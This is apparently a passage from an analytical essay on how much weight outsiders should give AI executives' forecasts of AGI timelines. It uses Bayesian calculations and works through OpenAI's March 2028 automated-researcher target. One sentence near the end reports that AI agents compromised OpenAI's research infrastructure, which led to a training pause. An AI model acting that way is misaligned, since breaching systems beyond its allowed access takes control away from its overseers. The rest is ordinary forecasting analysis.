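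The same test could be applied to AI executives by comparing what they say on podcasts with what they put in documents where a wrong number would hurt them. A laboratory head who names 2028 on stage but budgets for 2035 would fail. Anthropic's prospectus can't be used for this comparison because it gives no date for powerful AI.

### Forecasts that are hard to check

In ordinary business, the closest equivalent to a timeline claim is a manager's forecast of the company's earnings. The manager has inside information, and investors know that he can gain from a change in the share price. In 2005, Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken examined whether managers slanted these forecasts to suit their incentives, such as trading in their own shares, and whether this depended on how easily investors could detect the slant.

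Managers' incentives had less influence on their earnings forecasts where earnings were fairly predictable, so that a slanted forecast would stand out. Where earnings were hard to predict, forecasts leaned more toward whatever suited the manager. Sometimes that meant a gloomy forecast, which can, for instance, discourage competitors from entering the market. Investors' reactions allowed for the predictable part of the bias when the news was good, but not, at first, when it was bad.

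Rogers and Stocken could not observe what the managers privately believed, so they inferred bias from the gap between forecasts and results. That gap also includes honest mistakes, which are more common in unpredictable businesses. But the errors varied with the managers' incentives, which points to deliberate slanting. Their finding fits Tergiman and Villeval's experiment on deniable lies.

AI timelines are far harder to check than next quarter's earnings, so on this evidence executives' incentives should affect their timeline claims more than their earnings forecasts. Investors are used to overly optimistic executives and correct for that, but the finding about bad news suggests they may be slower to discount a warning. However, a warning that AI will soon be dangerously powerful can also help to sell shares.

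### From quarterly earnings to AI timelines

None of these studies tested forecasts about AI, so applying them to timeline claims means judging which of their conditions still hold.

Of the conditions in these studies, the conflict of interest carries over best to AI executives. Listeners know that the executives have a stake, just as estimators knew that their advisers had one and investors could find out which bank had underwritten a share. The laboratory and market results both suggest that such listeners will discount the executives' claims, and that many will discount them too little. But in the number game the listener knew the exact size and direction of the bias, whereas people still argue about whether strict regulation would help or hurt Anthropic. A listener who has the direction wrong could adjust for the bias and end up further from the truth.

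Investors get much less feedback on AGI forecasts than on analysts' forecasts. A company reports earnings four times a year, so an analyst who covers ten companies can be checked against forty results annually. Large investors have watched thousands of recommendations succeed or fail, which is presumably how they learned to read "buy" as "hold". No forecast of AGI has come true yet, and the missed dates all come from a few speakers. An investment fund that is expert at discounting analysts' recommendations may therefore be little better than anyone else at discounting Hassabis's timelines.

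Fast feedback is also missing, though it may matter less than one would expect. Cai and Wang's players saw the truth within minutes, up to 31 times, but did not become better listeners. Estimators in the coin-jar experiment learned the true values in the last three rounds and did no better. If people can't learn to discount properly under such favourable conditions, they are unlikely to do so with forecasts that take years to fall due. The evidence from markets is a little more encouraging, but the people who learned successfully there were mostly professionals with money at risk.

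A direct experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could show several thousand people the same forecast, "AI will outperform researchers by 2028", and vary only the stated source: the head of an AI company about to sell shares, the same person after leaving, or an academic with no stake. Comparing how much each group changed its own predicted dates after reading the forecast would show how much people discount an executive's claim. The experiment would not show whether that discount is the right size, because that depends on how often executives would make the forecast if it were false.

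## How far one claim should move an outside observer

Listeners who can say roughly how much they trust an executive can calculate how far a claim should shift their beliefs, even though nobody can observe how often the executive would make that claim if it were false.

### What "soon" is worth

Let h be the probability that the speaker is truthful. A truthful speaker says "soon" 80% of the time when the milestone is near and 20% of the time when it isn't, because even honest insiders misread their evidence. Any other speaker says "soon" every time. The likelihood ratio of "soon" is then

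(0.8h + 1 − h) ÷ (0.2h + 1 − h)

The table applies this to a listener who starts with a 30% chance that the milestone is near.

| Trust in the speaker (h) | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | Chance after "soon" | Chance after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 33% | 10% |

A listener who half trusts the speaker raises their estimate that the milestone is near by 9 percentage points, about a quarter as much as one who trusts the speaker completely. When the milestone isn't near, this listener still hears "soon" 60% of the time, with 10 of those 60 points coming from honest mistakes and 50 from speakers who always say "soon". Even a little distrust has a large effect, since lowering trust (h) from 1 to 0.8 reduces the final estimate by 13 points.

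The last column doesn't change because only truthful speakers say "not soon". The likelihood ratio for that claim is 0.2h ÷ 0.8h, so h cancels and the odds fall to a quarter of what they were. Even a listener who distrusts an executive almost completely can therefore learn a lot in the rare case that he says AI is far off.

The two effects balance on average. With h at 0.5, the listener expects to hear "soon" 69% of the time and raise his estimate by 9 points, and to hear "not soon" 31% of the time and lower it by 20. If he expected his estimate to be higher on average after listening, he should have started with a higher one.

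### Claims that cost the speaker something

"Not soon" is a *statement against interest* here, a claim that pushes listeners away from the belief that would benefit the speaker. It deserves its full weight only if untruthful speakers never make it. Suppose they say "not soon" 30% of the time whatever the facts, perhaps to calm regulators before a hearing or to build a reputation for sobriety. With h at 0.2, the ratio becomes

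(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.7

The listener's 30% then falls to 23% instead of 10%, and his trust in the speaker matters again. With h at 0.5, the 30% falls to 16%.

Some recent statements from OpenAI appear to go against its own interest. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, warned of new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that by late November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, and wanted safeguards in place before each increase.

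A slowdown could cost OpenAI money, so these requests are some evidence that the three men take the danger seriously. But as claims about dates, the requests don't go against the men's interest. A limit on superintelligence matters only if somebody may soon build it, so an executive who asks for one is also telling investors that it is near, and an executive who always says "soon" could make the same request.

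Reluctance is even easier to express. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that he "reluctantly" saw a chance of over 60% that AI would do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He may well have been reluctant, but the forecast suited a company that was about to sell shares, so a listener should give it no more weight than an ordinary claim that this will happen soon.

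Hassabis's incentives are mixed. In the October interview where he shortened his forecast, he also argued that laws written before people understand the technology are almost bound to be wrong, and that wrong rules are worse than none, as 澎湃新闻 reports. Because he wants lawmakers to wait, he has some reason not to tell them that AGI is two or three years away, which counts slightly in favour of his date. But he still has a business to promote after leaving the top job at Google DeepMind. He runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May, and he cited its work as one basis for his optimism.

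### The same calculation in years

A listener who thinks in dates needs a different formula. Suppose he expects the milestone in 10 years, with a standard deviation of 6, and an executive says 2 years. If the listener thinks executives exaggerate by 3 years on average, he corrects the claim to 5. He then moves part of the way toward it:

new estimate = 10 + w × (5 − 10)

w = 6² ÷ (6² + noise variance)

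The noise variance measures how far the corrected claim typically is from the truth. If the variance is 25, w is 0.59 and the new estimate is about 7 years. If it is 100, w is 0.26 and the new estimate is about 8.7 years.

A noise variance of 25 could combine 4² = 16 from the executive's honest forecasts missing by about 4 years and 3² = 9 from his exaggeration varying by about 3 years around its average. Proof that he always exaggerates by exactly 3 years would remove the 9 and lower the listener's estimate from 7.0 to 6.5. If instead his honest forecasts were perfect, that would remove the 16 and lower the estimate to 6.0. With these numbers, doubts about his judgement limit how far the listener moves more than doubts about his honesty do.

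The formula can also move the listener's estimate later even when the executive names an earlier date than the listener expected. If the executive says 9 years, the listener corrects the claim to 12 and moves his own estimate up to 11.2. Any claim later than 7 years moves his estimate later.

The average exaggeration of 3 years is an assumption, and the best evidence for any figure is thin. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared many groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months was a good guess. If the same multiple held for longer forecasts, "two years" would mean two to six years, but Todd had no long forecasts to test this on.

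The noise variance needs even more care, especially when listeners start out very unsure. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These estimates roughly fit a bell curve centered 24 years away, with a standard deviation of 19 years.

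Suppose a listener with this prior hears Hassabis say AGI is two to three years away, and corrects that to 5.5 years. If the listener assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 5 years, his estimate drops from 24 years to under 7, so a single interview outweighs the whole panel. That standard deviation is too small. Founders tend to give early dates whether AGI is ten years away or thirty, so over a range this wide their claims are only loosely related to the truth. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the estimate falls only to about 19 years.

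### Evidence the listener already has

A claim should count only for what it adds to public knowledge. Suppose a listener gives a milestone a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A published benchmark result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises this to 43%. An executive has seen the same benchmark and an internal test with a ratio of 1.5, so his total evidence has a ratio of 4.5. He honestly reports that he finds this evidence strong.

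If the listener multiplies his odds by 4.5, he counts the benchmark twice and reaches 77%. Only the internal test is new to him, so he should multiply by 1.5, which gives 53%.

Clark says that his forecast comes from publicly available information, so a reader who has studied the same information learns only how Clark interprets it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a harder case because he seems independent. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). His evidence included METR's assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI's figures on its agents, and Anthropic's report that Claude led over 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1% in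 February.

An observer who has already accounted for those figures, and then updates again because Patel changed his mind, is counting them twice. Patel does add an argument. AI has become extremely good at mathematical problems with checkable answers, and he thinks AI research contains even more work of that kind, where persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas help. Theory matters less in AI research, because a laboratory only needs to know that a new method works.

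### Five executives who all say "soon"

Multiplying the ratios of several executives' claims is correct only if the executives share neither evidence nor reasons for speaking. In that case, five claims of "soon", each with a ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which would raise a 30% chance to 76%. The table shows what happens when the executives do share evidence or reasons, with h at 0.5 throughout.

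| What the five speakers share | Likelihood ratio of five "soons" | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 76% |
| The same evidence | 3.6 | 61% |
| The same evidence and the same character | 1.5 | 39% |
| The same character only | 1.3 | 36% |

If the five speakers share the same evidence but may differ in honesty, the listener mainly gains confidence that at least one of them is truthful. The ratio can then never exceed 4, the value for one fully trusted speaker. If, in addition, either all five are truthful or all five always say "soon", the other four claims add nothing to the first.

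The bottom row is the surprising one. Five speakers with separate evidence persuade the listener slightly *less* than one speaker does, if they are either all truthful or all untruthful. Truthful people with imperfect evidence would often disagree. Even if the milestone were near, all five would say "soon" only a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so their unanimity suggests that they would say it anyway:

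(0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5) = 1.3

A single dissenter would change this. If four said "soon" and one said "not soon", the listener would know that all five were truthful, and the ratio would be 4⁴ ÷ 4 = 64. No real group is so uniform, so 64 is not a usable estimate. Still, some disagreement among the heads of the leading laboratories would make the majority more believable. LeCun's dissent doesn't do this, because he has an interest in promoting a different approach.

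The laboratory heads read the same papers, hire from one another and raise money from many of the same investors, so they belong nearer the bottom of the table than the top. The calculation in years leads to the same conclusion. If 16 of the 25 units of noise variance come from errors that all executives share, one claim of two years moves the listener's estimate from 10 years to 7.0, five such claims move it to 6.7, and a thousand would not move it below 6.5.

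### Where to start from

All these calculations need a prior, which should come from people who don't gain from the answer. The people who come closest to that disagree enormously, and few of them are entirely disinterested.

The widest disagreement is in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

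Erdil works at Google DeepMind, so he has a stake too. His doubts are weak evidence of what he has seen there, because his median forecast was 2045 or later before he took the job. They could otherwise pass for a statement against interest, since the company's chair expects AGI in two to three years.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus fall in between. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their dates had moved two years later over the previous year. Their definition of AGI requires general robotic abilities, which an automated researcher wouldn't need. The forecasters also seem to be unusually keen on AI.

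The expert panels with the least commercial interest in AI have underestimated how fast it would progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasts for mathematics were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

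A panel's forecast can also go out of date quickly. In a survey published in August 2025 (METR, 2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI research would speed up the growth of effective computing power threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Fifteen months later, METR thought Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their old pace. The two measures differ, but anyone answering the survey question today would probably give a higher number.

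A listener in December 2026 should probably start from a somewhat earlier date than the expert panels give, though how much earlier is a matter of judgement. Adopting Kokotajlo's or Christiano's forecast would also be a mistake, because Patel invited guests with strong views.

### OpenAI and March 2028

OpenAI's claim of "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" is a good example to work through because it includes a date and others have forecast similar developments.

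OpenAI has described the milestone in several ways, so it needs a precise definition before anyone can assign it a probability. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of March 2028, an independent judge would agree that OpenAI has a system that can do a skilled researcher's job under supervision.

The prior comes from the most similar forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's 20% is for something harder than an automated researcher, but he allows nine more months for it. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo belongs to, has also forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028. In another of the group's updates a few months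 later (2026), one of his colleagues gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by 2035. An automated coder should be easier to build than an automated researcher. A prior of about 30% seems reasonable, and 10% or 55% would be defensible.

Then comes the claim. Say h is 0.5. Todd's scoring supports a higher figure, and the four misses among five settled predictions at AI Forecast Ledger support a lower one, though its sample is small and hand-picked. OpenAI's preparations to sell shares also argue for caution. Say too that an honest insider looking eighteen months ahead reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time, rather than 80%. The likelihood ratio is

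(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.85 ÷ 0.65 = 1.31

But the forecasters behind the prior had known about OpenAI's target for a year, and OpenAI had published many of the figures behind its optimism. If the prior already included half the weight of the claim, the listener should use the square root of the 1.31 ratio, which is 1.14, because two pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.14 each multiply to 1.31. This raises his estimate from 30% to 33%.

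The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 11% | 55% | 58% |
| Trust in OpenAI (h) | 0.2 | 31% | 0.9 | 38% |
| Accuracy of an honest insider | 60% | 31% | 90% | 36% |
| Share of the claim that is new | None | 30% | All | 36% |

The listener's prior matters far more than anything to do with OpenAI. Two people who disagree completely about the company's honesty end up 7 points apart, while two who trust it equally but take their priors from different forecasters end up 47 points apart. The claim itself is decisive only if the listener makes generous assumptions about everything at once. With h at 0.9, 90% accuracy and nothing already public, it raises a prior of 30% to 67%.

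How far a claim should move an observer also depends on who judges whether it came true. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, estimated a 43% chance that OpenAI's "research intern" met a strict version of that milestone, mainly because that version required the system to be autonomous. Suppose there is a 60% chance that OpenAI will announce an automated researcher on time, and a strict judge would agree with the announcement 43% of the time. The chance of an on-time success that satisfies the judge is then about 26%.

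A slowdown could also make the forecast wrong. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as the technology allows, and Christiano's figure has a similar condition. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, tighter security rules cut the computing power going to its Astra models by a further 59% in a week, but its researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. Pauses like these probably won't move a date in 2028 by much. An agreement among laboratories or a new law might, and even a 10% chance of one that delayed the milestone past March 2028 would lower the listener's probability from 33% back to 30%.

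For most purposes, OpenAI's claim changes little, but 30% was already high enough to warrant concern. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an airplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. Passengers should take that risk seriously even without confirmation from the airline's chief executive.

### "Nobody can know h"

A listener who can't measure an executive's honesty, h, can still evaluate a single claim using his average guess for h. Suppose he thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The top and bottom of the original formula are both linear in h, so he can use 0.5 and get a ratio of 1.5. (Averaging the ratios for 0.1 and 0.9, which are 1.07 and 2.93, would incorrectly give 2.0.) This shortcut fails when he hears several claims from the same person, because they all depend on the same unknown honesty.

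An observer who doesn't choose a value for h still uses one implicitly. Ignoring executives entirely sets h to zero, and repeating their dates without comment sets it close to 1.

A fairer objection is that people will pick whatever h supports the conclusion they already hold. Listeners can check for this by asking how they would have reacted to the opposite claim. If they dismiss Altman's "soon" as salesmanship, they should be ready to change their estimate a lot if Altman ever says "not soon". If they would dismiss that too, perhaps as an attempt to keep regulators away, they aren't reasoning about Altman's incentives.

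### "Judge the argument, not the speaker"

Others object that motives are irrelevant because an argument is good or bad whoever makes it. They are right when listeners can check the argument. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research without more computing power. Anyone can weigh Erdil's reasons without knowing who pays him, and someone who has done so carefully should give little extra weight to the fact that he believes them.

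However, the phrase "strong progress" contains no reasoning for outsiders to evaluate. OpenAI has published some of its evidence, but the judgement that the company is on course for March 2028 depends on models and results that outsiders can't see. They can only decide whether to trust that judgement, so they need to know what the speaker gains from making the claim.

Motives also affect which arguments people hear. Suppose there are ten equally strong arguments about whether the milestone is near, six of which each double the odds and four of which each halve them. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 2⁶ ÷ 2⁴ = 4, which raises a 30% probability to 63%. If an executive presents only the six favourable arguments, all of them sound, the ratio is 64. A listener who judges each on its merits but forgets that the executive chose them will end up at 96%. The listener would do better to hear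 the case from two people who disagree. When Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together, he expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought.
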